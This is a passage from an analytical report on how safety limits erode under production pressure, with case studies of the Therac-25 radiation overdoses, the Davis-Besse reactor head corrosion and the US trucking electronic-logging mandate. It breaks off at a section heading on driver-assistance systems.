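Leveson and Turner suspect that the factor came from multiplying the probability of a switch failing, typically about 1 in 100,000, by the probabilities of other protections failing. Such a calculation covers only the faults included in it. If software caused the Hamilton accident, a better switch may have made almost no difference.

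When staff at Yakima asked about the striped burn on their first patient, AECL replied in February 1986 that neither the machine nor operator error could have caused it, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was one reason the staff had not believed there was an overdose. They considered the patient's heating pad as a possible cause and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the burn.

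After the first Tyler overdose, an AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. Hager recalled that the company also denied knowing of any earlier accidents, although it certainly knew of the Hamilton case. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April 1986, and four days later it overdosed a second patient.

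### The proceed key

When the Therac-25 detected a fault, it either suspended treatment, which forced the operator to reset the whole machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P", for proceed, and continue with the same settings. The operator could do this five times before the machine suspended treatment.

The machine paused routinely. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. Many messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development.

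The operator at Tyler testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her trainers had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. On 21 March 1986 the machine paused and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine listed this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later testified meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed only 6 of 202 units delivered, because the intense beam had saturated the instruments that measured it. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she could not see or hear the patient. She pressed "P" to continue treatment, as she had on many other days, and the patient received a second burst as he was getting up to find help.

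Pressing the key was reasonable given the information she had. It had been the right response to almost every earlier pause, and the screen indicated an underdose. The Hamilton operator had likewise seen "no dose" after each attempt and kept pressing until the machine suspended treatment. When a stop occurs dozens of times a day for trivial reasons and operators can clear it with one keystroke, it works as an advisory limit, even if its designers meant it to be an enforced one. The high-level alarm at Texas City had lost its value in much the same way.

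Schedules probably added to the pressure, but there is little evidence for this. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients in two years. A course of treatment could take 20 to 30 sessions or more, so if most patients had that many, the machine gave roughly 20 to 30 treatments each working day. It continued treating patients later on the day of the first Tyler overdose, and the Hamilton machine treated six more people after the overdose there. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) claims that faster computerised set-up on the earlier machines let hospitals treat more patients per day, but gives no source. Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative* describes a different benefit, that operators had more time to talk with patients. Leveson and Turner's account includes no testimony that an operator pressed "P" because patients were waiting.

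### What is known about AECL's motives

AECL and CGR cited competitive pressures when they ended their partnership in 1981. The Therac-25's new accelerator design was more compact and cheaper to produce, and the machine saved hospitals the cost of a second one. Before the first installation, operators complained that entering a prescription took too long, so AECL let them copy existing values by pressing the return key. Leveson and Turner count this among the changes that made the machine easier to use but less safe.

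None of this shows that AECL removed the interlocks to save money. Leveson and Turner say that companies in general remove interlocks either because they think hardware backups are not worth the expense or because they trust software more, but they do not say which applied to AECL. Documents record BP's budget targets and rejected flare connections, but no comparable documents about the Therac-25 have come to light.

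Overconfidence would explain the decision equally well, and there is better evidence for it, including the 1983 safety analysis, which left out software errors. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first overdose, and Leveson argues that AECL mistook this reliability for safety. By the rule of three, 30,000 safe treatments exclude only a risk above 1 in 10,000 per treatment, and a clinic giving 25 treatments a day would reach 10,000 in less than two years.

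The company's conduct after the accidents is harder to explain by overconfidence alone. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults suspend treatment and to install an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three. It did not install the device, and both overdoses at Tyler happened afterward. Cost, fear of lawsuits and a sincere belief that it had already solved the problem could each explain AECL's response, and the record does not show which of them did.

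### The remedies

On 15 April 1986, after the second Tyler overdose, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape the switch open, after which treatment could continue. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and that it implied that the inconvenience to operators outweighed the need to disable the key. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective plan.

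AECL's first plan, in June, included a hardware circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. The existing software waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. But the FDA and AECL exchanged drafts for months. The agency asked for a test plan in July and did not receive one until November. Hospitals kept using the machine in the meantime, and the second Yakima patient received his overdose before AECL had installed any of the changes, which an AECL manager said would have prevented it.

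The FDA then stopped accepting repairs to one fault at a time. An internal memorandum noted that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. On 10 February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise American hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and Canada's regulator did the same. The FDA also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. Hospitals and their physicists had pressed for many of the changes. In March they met with the regulators and AECL, and the group agreed on a list of priorities in one day.

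The final plan, in July, contained more than 20 changes, including the single-pulse shutdown, an independent sensor and interlock for the turntable, and a rule that every fault in dose measurement would suspend treatment instead of pausing it. A further safety analysis, finished in November 1988, called for ten hardware changes. A consultant had inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection and found no errors in its paths, but could not be confident that it was reliable. AECL therefore added interlocks for both functions that worked without the computer, and expected to finish installing them by mid-1989, three years after the deaths at Tyler.

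## Nuclear power plants: limits written into the operating licence

The operating limits of an American nuclear plant are part of its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors, approves the limits before the plant runs and must approve any change to them. A reactor's owner has much less freedom than BP, which had no maximum liquid level on its list for the tower at Texas City, or AECL, which decided largely for itself which interlocks the Therac-25 needed. Even so, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a hole through six inches of steel on top of the reactor while the measured leakage stayed within its limit.

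### Technical specifications

The limits are in the plant's technical specifications, which are Appendix A of the licence (Lochbaum 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). The limits come from the plant's safety analysis, which calculates how the reactor would behave in an accident. In an NRC example, an analysis that assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi leads to a limit of 1,325 psi. The certified limit is therefore also a validated one if the analysis is sound.

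The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, requires several kinds of entry, four of which govern daily operation:

- A safety limit applies to a quantity, such as pressure, that must stay within bounds to protect the barriers around the radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds it, the owner must shut down and may not restart until the NRC agrees.
- A limiting safety system setting is the point at which an automatic device acts, for example by shutting down the reactor. The owner must set it so that the device corrects the problem before the reactor reaches the safety limit.
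- A limiting condition for operation is the minimum equipment or performance that the plant needs to run safely. If the plant falls short, operators must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit.
- A surveillance requirement is a test, calibration or inspection to confirm that equipment works and that the plant is within its limits.

On a reactor, a missing trip or skipped alarm checks, as at Texas City, would breach the licence.

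According to the NRC, most limiting conditions require all the duplicate parts of a safety system to be working, so that a single failure cannot disable it. A plant with one of two emergency pumps out of service is still safe unless the other pump fails, and the specifications restrict how long the owner may rely on the remaining pump. The time allowed can be short. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem* describes a limit that keeps fuel from boiling its cooling water too violently. Operators have two hours to get back within it, and then four more to cut the reactor's power below 25%.

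The NRC and the owner settle these times in advance, when no repair is under way and no sales are at stake, so a shift supervisor with a broken pump does not have to weigh risk against a day's revenue. The industry has sometimes sought looser limits. In July 2006 it asked the NRC to let reactors momentarily exceed safety limits, and the agency refused in August 2007.

### What a shutdown costs

A 1,000-megawatt plant running at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If it sells that electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, each day of shutdown costs the owner $1.2 million in sales. The owner saves little by shutting down, because staff and debt still cost the same.

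Small increases in power are also valuable. If the same plant raises its output by 1.6%, or 16 megawatts, and runs 92% of the time, it sells about 129,000 more megawatt-hours a year, worth about $6.4 million.

Until the 1990s, American electricity companies could pass most of their costs on to customers, including the cost of a shutdown ordered by a regulator. After deregulation, shareholders bore more of the loss, as the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002) noted in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*.

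### The licensed power limit

The licence also sets the maximum heat that the reactor core may produce, in megawatts thermal. About a third of this heat becomes electricity. Many of the safety analyses assume the licensed maximum, because a hotter core is harder to cool after an accident.

Flows and temperatures fluctuate, and so do the instruments that measure them, so a reactor running at its power limit will sometimes read slightly above it. It is difficult to allow for this without letting owners run slightly above the limit all the time. On the illustrative plant, an extra 0.5% of power all year would bring in about $2 million.

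From 1980 the industry relied on an NRC document known as the Jordan memo to decide what counted as compliance. The NRC replaced it in August 2007. *Licensed Power Limit* (2007), a set of slides for a meeting with the agency that November, said the change had left the meaning of compliance uncertain. The slides called for the NRC to define "steady state" and allow for normal variation, and described the matter as "not a safety issue". The NRC issued revised guidance in February 2009, as its list of *Regulatory Issue Summaries* records. Under this guidance, operators may not deliberately raise power above the limit for any length of time. Small fluctuations outside their control are acceptable if the operators bring the power back down.

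### Raising the limit lawfully

An owner who wants a plant to produce more power can apply for a power uprate, which is an amendment to the licence. The public can comment and request a hearing, and the NRC's staff review the owner's analyses before deciding. By January 2022 the agency had approved 171 uprates, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*. Together they added about 8,030 megawatts of electricity, equivalent to the output of eight new reactors.

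The evidence that an owner needs depends on the size of the increase:

| Type of uprate | Typical increase | What the owner changes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | under 2% | flow meters | proof that the plant measures its power more precisely |
| Stretch | 2–7% | instrument settings | analysis showing that the existing design has enough margin |
| Extended | up to 20% | turbines, pumps, generators, transformers | full analysis of the modified plant at higher power |

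The smallest type of power increase lets a reactor produce more heat without being strengthened. Operators calculate a reactor's power partly from the flow of water into its steam generators or vessel. If that calculation could be wrong by 2%, the safety analysis has to be done at 102% power, in case a reactor measured at 100% is really running at 102%. If the owner then installs an ultrasonic flow meter that cuts the possible error to 0.4%, the reactor can run at 101.6% and still not exceed the 102% in the analysis. The NRC approved an increase of this size for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, raising its limit from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts thermal (*Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3*).

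When an owner relies on more accurate measurement to justify running a plant with less margin, the measurement has to be as accurate as claimed. In January 2004 the NRC approved a 1.6% power uprate for the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the supplier, Westinghouse, then warned the owner that its ultrasonic flow meter might be too inaccurate to support the increase. The owner had not yet raised the power, and in May the NRC restored the old limit at the owner's request. The agency later re-examined its general approvals of such meters and withdrew the one for Westinghouse's Crossflow model.

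Production pressure openly influences power uprates. EPRI's *Facilitating Power Uprates at Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the industry's research institute, has owners determine the largest technically possible increase, then choose a size based on the energy market and the business case. Owners make the commercial argument before the change, in an application that the regulator can refuse. US aviation regulators have used a similar arrangement for their cap on Boeing 737 output.

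Waiting for the NRC's decision also costs owners money. When the NRC had approved 105 uprates, it generally took six to eight months to decide on the smallest type and 12 to 16 months on the others, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *New plant from old*. A 15% uprate on the illustrative plant would add about $60 million a year in sales, so a 12 to 16 month review could delay $60–80 million of sales if the new equipment were ready. Data centres, which need steady power day and night, have given owners another reason to want the extra output.

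In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its licensing decisions, including those on uprates. The best arguments for deadlines are the sums above and the NRC's long experience with similar applications. The argument against them is that a reviewer running out of time feels the same schedule pressure as a plant manager. Fort Calhoun's case gives that concern some support, because the flaw in the evidence emerged only after the NRC had approved the uprate.

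### Davis-Besse: a leak below the limit

Davis-Besse is an 882-megawatt reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, which FirstEnergy owned and ran at the time. Water under high pressure cools its fuel and carries dissolved boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. A steel lid six inches thick, called the reactor vessel head, closes the top of the vessel that holds the fuel. A thin layer of stainless steel lines the inside of the head, which has 69 tubes called nozzles passing through it for the control rods.

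GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit for Congress, describes two limits on leaks in the plant's specifications. The plant could lose up to 1 gallon of coolant per minute from sources that operators had not identified. No leakage was allowed through the pressure boundary, the metal that holds the coolant in, and operators who found any had to shut down within 36 hours (the inspector general gives 30). Operators could track the total loss of water from day to day, but they had to find the leak to know that they had breached the stricter limit.

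Until mid-1998 the plant leaked about 0.06 gallons of coolant per minute or less from unidentified sources. The leak rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly through a faulty relief valve. FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25, roughly three or four times the old figure. NRC inspectors knew about the increase but did not pursue it aggressively, because the rate was well below 1 gallon per minute.

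Another sign was that boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the building around the reactor. The coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and FirstEnergy made the work routine maintenance. The acid also clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and some filters held particles of rust. In 1999 reports, the NRC called these problems a "distraction to plant personnel". A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the head. The inspector did not recall it, but said he would not have thought the condition significant at the time. Company records showed that staff had cleaned the head before restarting the reactor, but they had not finished the job.

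This looks like normalisation of deviance, as with the Challenger's O-rings. The leakage limit made this easier because it defined when a leak required action, and inspectors took a lower reading as a sign that the leak did not matter. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less often and asked fewer questions.

### The shutdown order

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. A crack that ran all the way round could let the pressure shoot a control rod out of the reactor, leaving a hole through which coolant would escape. On 3 August the NRC asked the owners of all 69 reactors of this general type how they would check for such cracks. Inspections required a shutdown, and the NRC wanted the owners of the 12 reactors at highest risk to carry them out by 31 December or explain why they could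 safely wait.

FirstEnergy wanted to delay inspecting Davis-Besse until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, could reduce the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio and would expose inspectors to more radiation. Its technical case relied on earlier inspections, but the photographs from them were too poor to support it. Inspections had found cracks in all six of the other operating reactors from the same manufacturer. By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an inspection or a delay that the NRC had accepted.

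The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December. The agency had used such an order against an operating plant only once, in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom. The director of its reactor office wrote in a cover memo that running the plant past the deadline without an inspection was "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers had no legal objection, and the draft went to the five commissioners on 21 November.

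Their assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not on 5 January. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date to give owners time to find scarce equipment and crews. The draft order rested on a different argument, that nobody could confirm the nozzles' condition without inspecting them. But the staff ended up defending the date, which was easy to bargain over because they had chosen it for convenience.

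On 27 November an NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked what the company could offer instead. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, the earliest date it could get new fuel. Until then, it would run the coolant at 598°F instead of 605°F and assign an extra operator to deal with any accident.

Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met that day to consider the offer, and voted twice. In the first vote, three people preferred the order to the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether anyone expected a nozzle to fail, or another serious event, before 16 February, and nobody did. The director accepted the offer the following day, and the NRC never issued the order.

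The NRC can act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, so doubt about the nozzles was a reason to shut the plant down. Asking instead whether an accident was likely within 11 weeks made it much easier for FirstEnergy to justify continued operation, because uncertainty now worked in its favour. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof on the night before the Challenger launch.

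### The hole in the head

After shutting down the reactor on 16 February 2002, FirstEnergy found 24 cracks in five nozzles, by the inspector general's count. The cracks were no worse than the NRC's staff had predicted. During repairs in early March, workers found a cavity that nobody had predicted, about the size of a pineapple, where acid from the leaks had dissolved the full six inches of steel beside one nozzle.

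Only the stainless steel lining, no more than about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held the coolant in. It was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the fuel could have melted if the emergency systems had also failed. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months, but cautioned that it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing. FirstEnergy's original plan would have kept the reactor running for another six weeks.

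The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the wish to save FirstEnergy money had "in large part" driven the delay. He also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. Staff had worried about defending an order in court, but the company's president said he had told the director that he would shut the plant down voluntarily if the NRC asked, and the director confirmed this. The director also told investigators that he had lacked a regulatory basis for the order, although he had sent it forward himself.

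The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, their chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), replied that the August request had always let owners justify a later date. He wrote that safety had come first and that the expert staff had agreed a short delay posed no significant concern. He added that the staff had been right about the cracks, and that judging them by a cavity nobody had known about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He accepted that they should have documented their reasons sooner, as the NRC had taken a year to send FirstEnergy a written rationale.

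Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, and the delay did not cause the hole. The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same damage. But the reason for inspecting was that nobody knew the condition of the head, and the staff's estimate covered only the danger they already had in mind. GAO's consultants also thought the estimate too uncertain to be of much use, and GAO wrote that the risk exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts. In its 2004 response, the NRC called GAO's claim about the risk level factually incorrect.

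### Production before safety

*Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, a presentation of findings by the company's own investigators, blames "a focus on production, established by management", together with doing the minimum to satisfy the regulator. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, reached a similar view in a confidential report leaked to the New York Times. The institute warned other owners that they might have the same problem, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

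Staff did only the minimum, which helps to explain how a plant with so many enforced limits could deteriorate so far. They kept the leak rate below 1 gallon per minute and cleaned the coolers, so no reading in the control room reached a level that required a shutdown. The specifications also prohibited the leak that was destroying the reactor vessel head, but that limit was effective only if someone inspected for it.

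The evidence about the NRC is more mixed. One of its official goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden" on owners, and the director said he could properly consider their costs as long as safety came first. Concern for owners' costs explains the six-week delay better than it explains the missed corrosion. The NRC's own task force attributed the corrosion to other failures, including the agency's failure to put together information it already had. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the task force judged the damage preventable. A shortage of inspectors at the regional office, which had sent people to plants it considered worse, also contributed. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) reports that in 2004 the NRC acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its work during the plant's refuelling in 2000.

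Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, upkeep and replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005, and in 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements to the agency about the reactor vessel head. The two payments together came to about a twentieth of the shutdown's cost.

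The NRC now requires more thorough inspections of reactor heads. GAO also wanted the agency to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, because in 2001 NRC staff had used guidance meant for licence amendments. That guidance listed five safety principles, and the staff had let Davis-Besse keep running even though, by their own account, it did not explicitly meet four of them. The NRC replied that its existing guidance on shutdowns was sufficient.

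## Trucking in the United States: driving-hour limits enforced by a device

Unlike the NRC, which licenses individual reactors at known sites, the American trucking regulator has to enforce its limits on a great many firms, some of them a single driver with one truck. For decades drivers recorded their own hours on paper, and many falsified the records. In December 2017 the government began requiring a device that records driving automatically, but it did not change the permitted hours or drivers' pay. Large firms already used such devices and most small ones did not, so researchers could compare the two to see how drivers responded when one limit became harder to break.

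### The hours limit and the evidence for it

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the limits. For drivers who carry goods, FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* lists three that apply each day:

- They may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty.
- They may not drive beyond the 14th consecutive hour after coming on duty, and time off during the day does not extend this window.
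- They must take a 30-minute break once they have driven for eight hours without an interruption of that length.

FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) gave the break rule its present form by counting only driving time toward the eight hours, which had previously included other work too. It also allows up to two extra hours in adverse driving conditions.

Tired drivers crash more often, but no experiment identifies 11 hours as the point where driving becomes unsafe. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) reviews two 2011 studies with different findings. Blanco and colleagues recorded drivers at work and found that the risk of a crash or near-crash differed little between the eighth and eleventh hours of driving, but rose with total hours at work, including hours not spent driving. Jovanis and colleagues used crash records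 and found no upward trend in risk among drivers hauling full loads until the eleventh hour, when it tripled. Some evidence therefore supports the certified 11-hour limit, but a driver's failure point is much less definite than a crane's.

### From paper logs to a device

A driver with a paper log could falsify it by writing down a later start or entering an hour of driving as rest. In a 1992 survey by Braver and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, about three-quarters of 1,249 long-haul drivers admitted that they regularly broke the hours rules, and 19 per cent said they had fallen asleep at the wheel in the previous month.

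Congress called for electronic logs in 2012, and FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) set out the requirement. The device connects to the engine and records driving time whenever the truck moves. It does not stop the truck when the driver reaches the 11-hour limit. An inspector has to pull the driver over, read the log and order the driver off the road, so a driver who isn't inspected that day can keep driving past the limit.

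The device also relies on the driver to record whether parked time was work or rest. A driver who waits for hours at a loading dock can log the wait as rest, so those hours don't count toward the separate weekly limits.

### A 600-mile day

Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. to collect a load that has to travel 600 miles that day, and the warehouse takes until 10:30 to load the truck. The 14-hour window closes at 8 p.m., which leaves nine hours for driving and half an hour for a break, so the driver has to average 67 mph. Without the wait, the driver could use all 11 hours of the driving limit and average 55 mph.

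At 60 mph, the driver would still be 60 miles short at 8 p.m. and would have to rest for ten hours before driving the last hour. With a paper log, the driver could have written down a 7 a.m. start, arrived at 9 p.m. and appeared to comply. The device would record that last hour as driving. The driver could still log the whole morning as rest, so that the window began at 10:30, but this works only when the wait comes before the day's first drive.

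Almost all long-distance drivers who haul full loads are paid by the mile or load, and few are paid for waiting. A day's pay is roughly the rate per mile multiplied by speed and hours driven. At an illustrative 60 cents a mile, a driver earns $324 for nine hours at 60 mph, about $360 for nine hours at 67 mph, and nothing for the 4.5 hours at the dock. Drivers used to be able to make up for a bad morning by driving longer or faster. The device makes driving longer much riskier but doesn't stop them from driving faster.

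The wait in this example is longer than usual. Dunn and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about one stop in ten ran past the normal two hours, by an average of 1.4 hours. Still, Karen Levy, a legal scholar and sociologist who interviewed drivers for a book on the devices, told Truckers News that many of them say waiting time and low pay are the industry's real problems (*New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*).

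### What happened when enforcement began

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested whether drivers had responded to the device mandate by speeding, in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*. According to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they had data on four million roadside inspections and every crash serious enough for federal records from January 2017 to 1 September 2018. Enforcement was light from 18 December 2017 and became strict on 1 April 2018, when penalties for driving without a device went up.

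Eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier formed the control group. The researchers measured how each outcome changed at smaller carriers and subtracted the change at the large ones, a method called difference-in-differences. A hard winter or a busy year for freight should affect both groups, so the subtraction should remove that effect.

The researchers gave their early, unadjusted figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (ELD stands for electronic logging device). The last two columns compare roughly the first eight months of 2018 with the same months of 2017.

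| Carrier | Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | 10.6% before the mandate, 8.0% under light enforcement, 6.0% under strict | up 43.4% | up 11.6% |
| 2–6 trucks | fell | up 18.6% | up by a similar amount |
| Large fleets | almost no change | up 6.5% | slight fall, not statistically significant |

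Carriers with one truck had 43% fewer driving-hour violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers, and may have risen. Scott and colleagues use a term from criminology, offence displacement, to describe a shift from a monitored offence to an unmonitored one.

Small carriers had more lost time to make up. A large carrier can keep spare trailers at its customers' warehouses, so a driver can drop off an empty trailer and leave with a full one. A driver with one truck usually has to wait while the warehouse loads it. Small carriers' violation rates levelled off at 5–6% instead of falling to zero, probably because inspections are infrequent.

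### How strong the evidence is

The design is much better than a plain before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that small and large carriers would have followed the same trend without the mandate. Self-employed drivers with one truck operate very differently from large fleets, and may take on more work when freight prices rise. The researchers adjusted for national freight volume, new registrations and the number of inspections, but not for how many miles the small carriers drove, so extra mileage could account for part of the rise in crashes and speeding tickets.

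The result for hours violations is the most secure, because the effect was large and grew when enforcement tightened. The rise in unsafe driving is also reasonably well supported, since it was greatest among the carriers the mandate affected most. The finding on crashes is weaker. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) reported that an early version of the study had found no measurable effect on crashes.

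Any benefit would also have been hard to detect. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Crashes involving tractor-trailers and similar trucks killed about 3,300 people a year from 2016 to 2021. Chance alone would typically change a total of that size by more than 50 from one year to the next, so national death counts cannot show whether the mandate saved 26 lives. Overdrive's *ELDs and highway safety* (2022) found more truck crashes, injuries and deaths in the four years after the mandate than in the four before, but chance variation also limits what can be concluded from that comparison.

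*Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (Elking, 2022) used a difference-in-differences analysis of road deaths and concluded that the mandate did not reduce deaths and may have increased them, which is similar to Scott and colleagues' conclusion. Before the mandate, carriers with more of the devices had fewer crashes, but those carriers had chosen to buy the devices and may have been more careful in other ways.

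Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, reported the opposite trend in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, saying that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, but the mandate already applied for more than three months of the first period, and the two periods covered different seasons. An industry-wide total can also fall while small carriers' violations rise. His count is a reason not to extend the study's result to all truck drivers, but it does not refute the study.

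The National Academies accept that hours violations have fallen, citing an FMCSA estimate of 35%, but consider the net effect on safety uncertain. In a federal study of 967 crashes, published in 2006, 13% of the trucks had fatigued drivers and 23% were going too fast for the conditions, so a modest increase in speeding could cancel out the benefit of less fatigue.

### Speed limiters

A speed limiter would enforce a limit on the truck directly. It is a software setting in the engine's control computer that prevents the engine from driving the truck above a chosen speed. The European Union requires limiters on heavy trucks, set at 90 km/h (56 mph), and Ontario and Quebec require them at 105 km/h (65 mph).

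An early federal report estimated that speed limiters could save about 30 lives a year but called the benefits of a mandate "questionable", according to FleetOwner. In 2006 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents fleets, joined the campaign group Road Safe America and others in petitioning for a limit of 68 mph. In 2016 FMCSA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle standards, proposed a rule for vehicles above 26,000 pounds. They analysed limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph but never chose one, as Transport Topics' *FMCSA Abandons Speed Limiter Proposals for Heavy Trucks* reports.

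FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew their truck speed-limiter proposal on 24 July 2025 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). According to Safety+Health, they said the proposal "lacks a sufficiently clear and compelling safety justification" and admitted significant gaps in the data on benefits and costs. PolicyRisk's *Federal Agencies Pull Back Plan for Truck Speed Limiters* reports that they were also concerned that a federal cap could displace the states' authority over speed limits.

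Many large fleets already limit their trucks' speed, so a speed-limiter mandate would cost them little and would slow their competitors. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small operators, objects that trucks moving more slowly than the cars around them cause collisions. Other objectors said a cap would reduce drivers' incomes. OOIDA's research foundation agreed that the logging devices had not improved safety, but warned in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals* that safety advocates might use the study to argue for limiters.

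The study supports such an argument, up to a point. In the 600-mile example, a 65 mph limiter would allow at most 585 miles in nine hours, so speeding could no longer get the load there in time. The driver would still have the unpaid wait to make up for, and could skip the break, falsify the morning's log or drive too fast on slower roads, since the limiter would still allow 60 mph through roadworks.

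### Devices that falsify the log

Whether a logging device can be trusted depends on the company that sells it, because manufacturers certify their own products and FMCSA adds them to a public register without requiring an independent test. The device's customer is the carrier whose hours it records, so a seller can attract business by making the record easy to change. According to *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (Gallagher, 2026), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, warned FMCSA in a 2024 crash report to tighten its requirements against fake logs.

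FMCSA removed 38 devices from the register in 2025, over 80% more than the year before, and announced an overhaul of its vetting that December. Land Line's *ELD crack down continues as feds revoke nine devices* reported that the register still held 992 devices in February 2026. The agency removed another 60 during 2026, and then 121 at once in November. Manufacturers withdrew 12 more.

Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown* reports several methods of fraud that officials described. Some carriers could phone a support line and have driving time erased and rest periods invented while the truck was moving. Others uploaded a false log during a roadside inspection. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, because someone had recorded a long drive as taking fewer hours than it did. In a government video, a driver makes one call and receives a new 14-hour window within seconds.

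This kind of fraud also distorts the evidence on driving hours, because inspectors find many violations by reading the log and count a driver with a convincing false log as compliant. Nobody knows how common devices that allow this fraud were in 2018, but if some drivers already had them, excess driving fell less than measured violations did.

Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) points out that many brands share the same underlying program, so faulty software can stay on sale under another name after FMCSA removes a device from its register. The carrier pays for the replacement, even though the manufacturer falsely certified the device. Carriers using the devices removed in November have until 12 January 2027 to replace them, and in the meantime FMCSA tells their drivers to use logging software or paper logs.

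ATA and OOIDA both support FMCSA's removal of logging devices from its register, Guthrie reports in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*. ATA wants third parties to certify the devices, and OOIDA wants a federal certification process. FMCSA was due to propose new rules for the devices in late 2026, and its overhaul could end self-certification by manufacturers, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). One of the 121 removed devices was back on the register within a week, but FMCSA did not say what had been wrong with it or what the manufacturer had changed.

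## Driver-assistance systems from Ford and Tesla: limits left largely to the driver

A truck's logging device records the driver's hours, but the driver still has to choose to stop. Driver-assistance systems in private cars depend on the driver even more, because the driver also has to notice when the car encounters something it cannot handle. In early 2024, two Fords that were steering themselves at more than 70 mph hit stationary vehicles without the cars or their drivers braking. The crashes killed three people.

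### Level 2 automation

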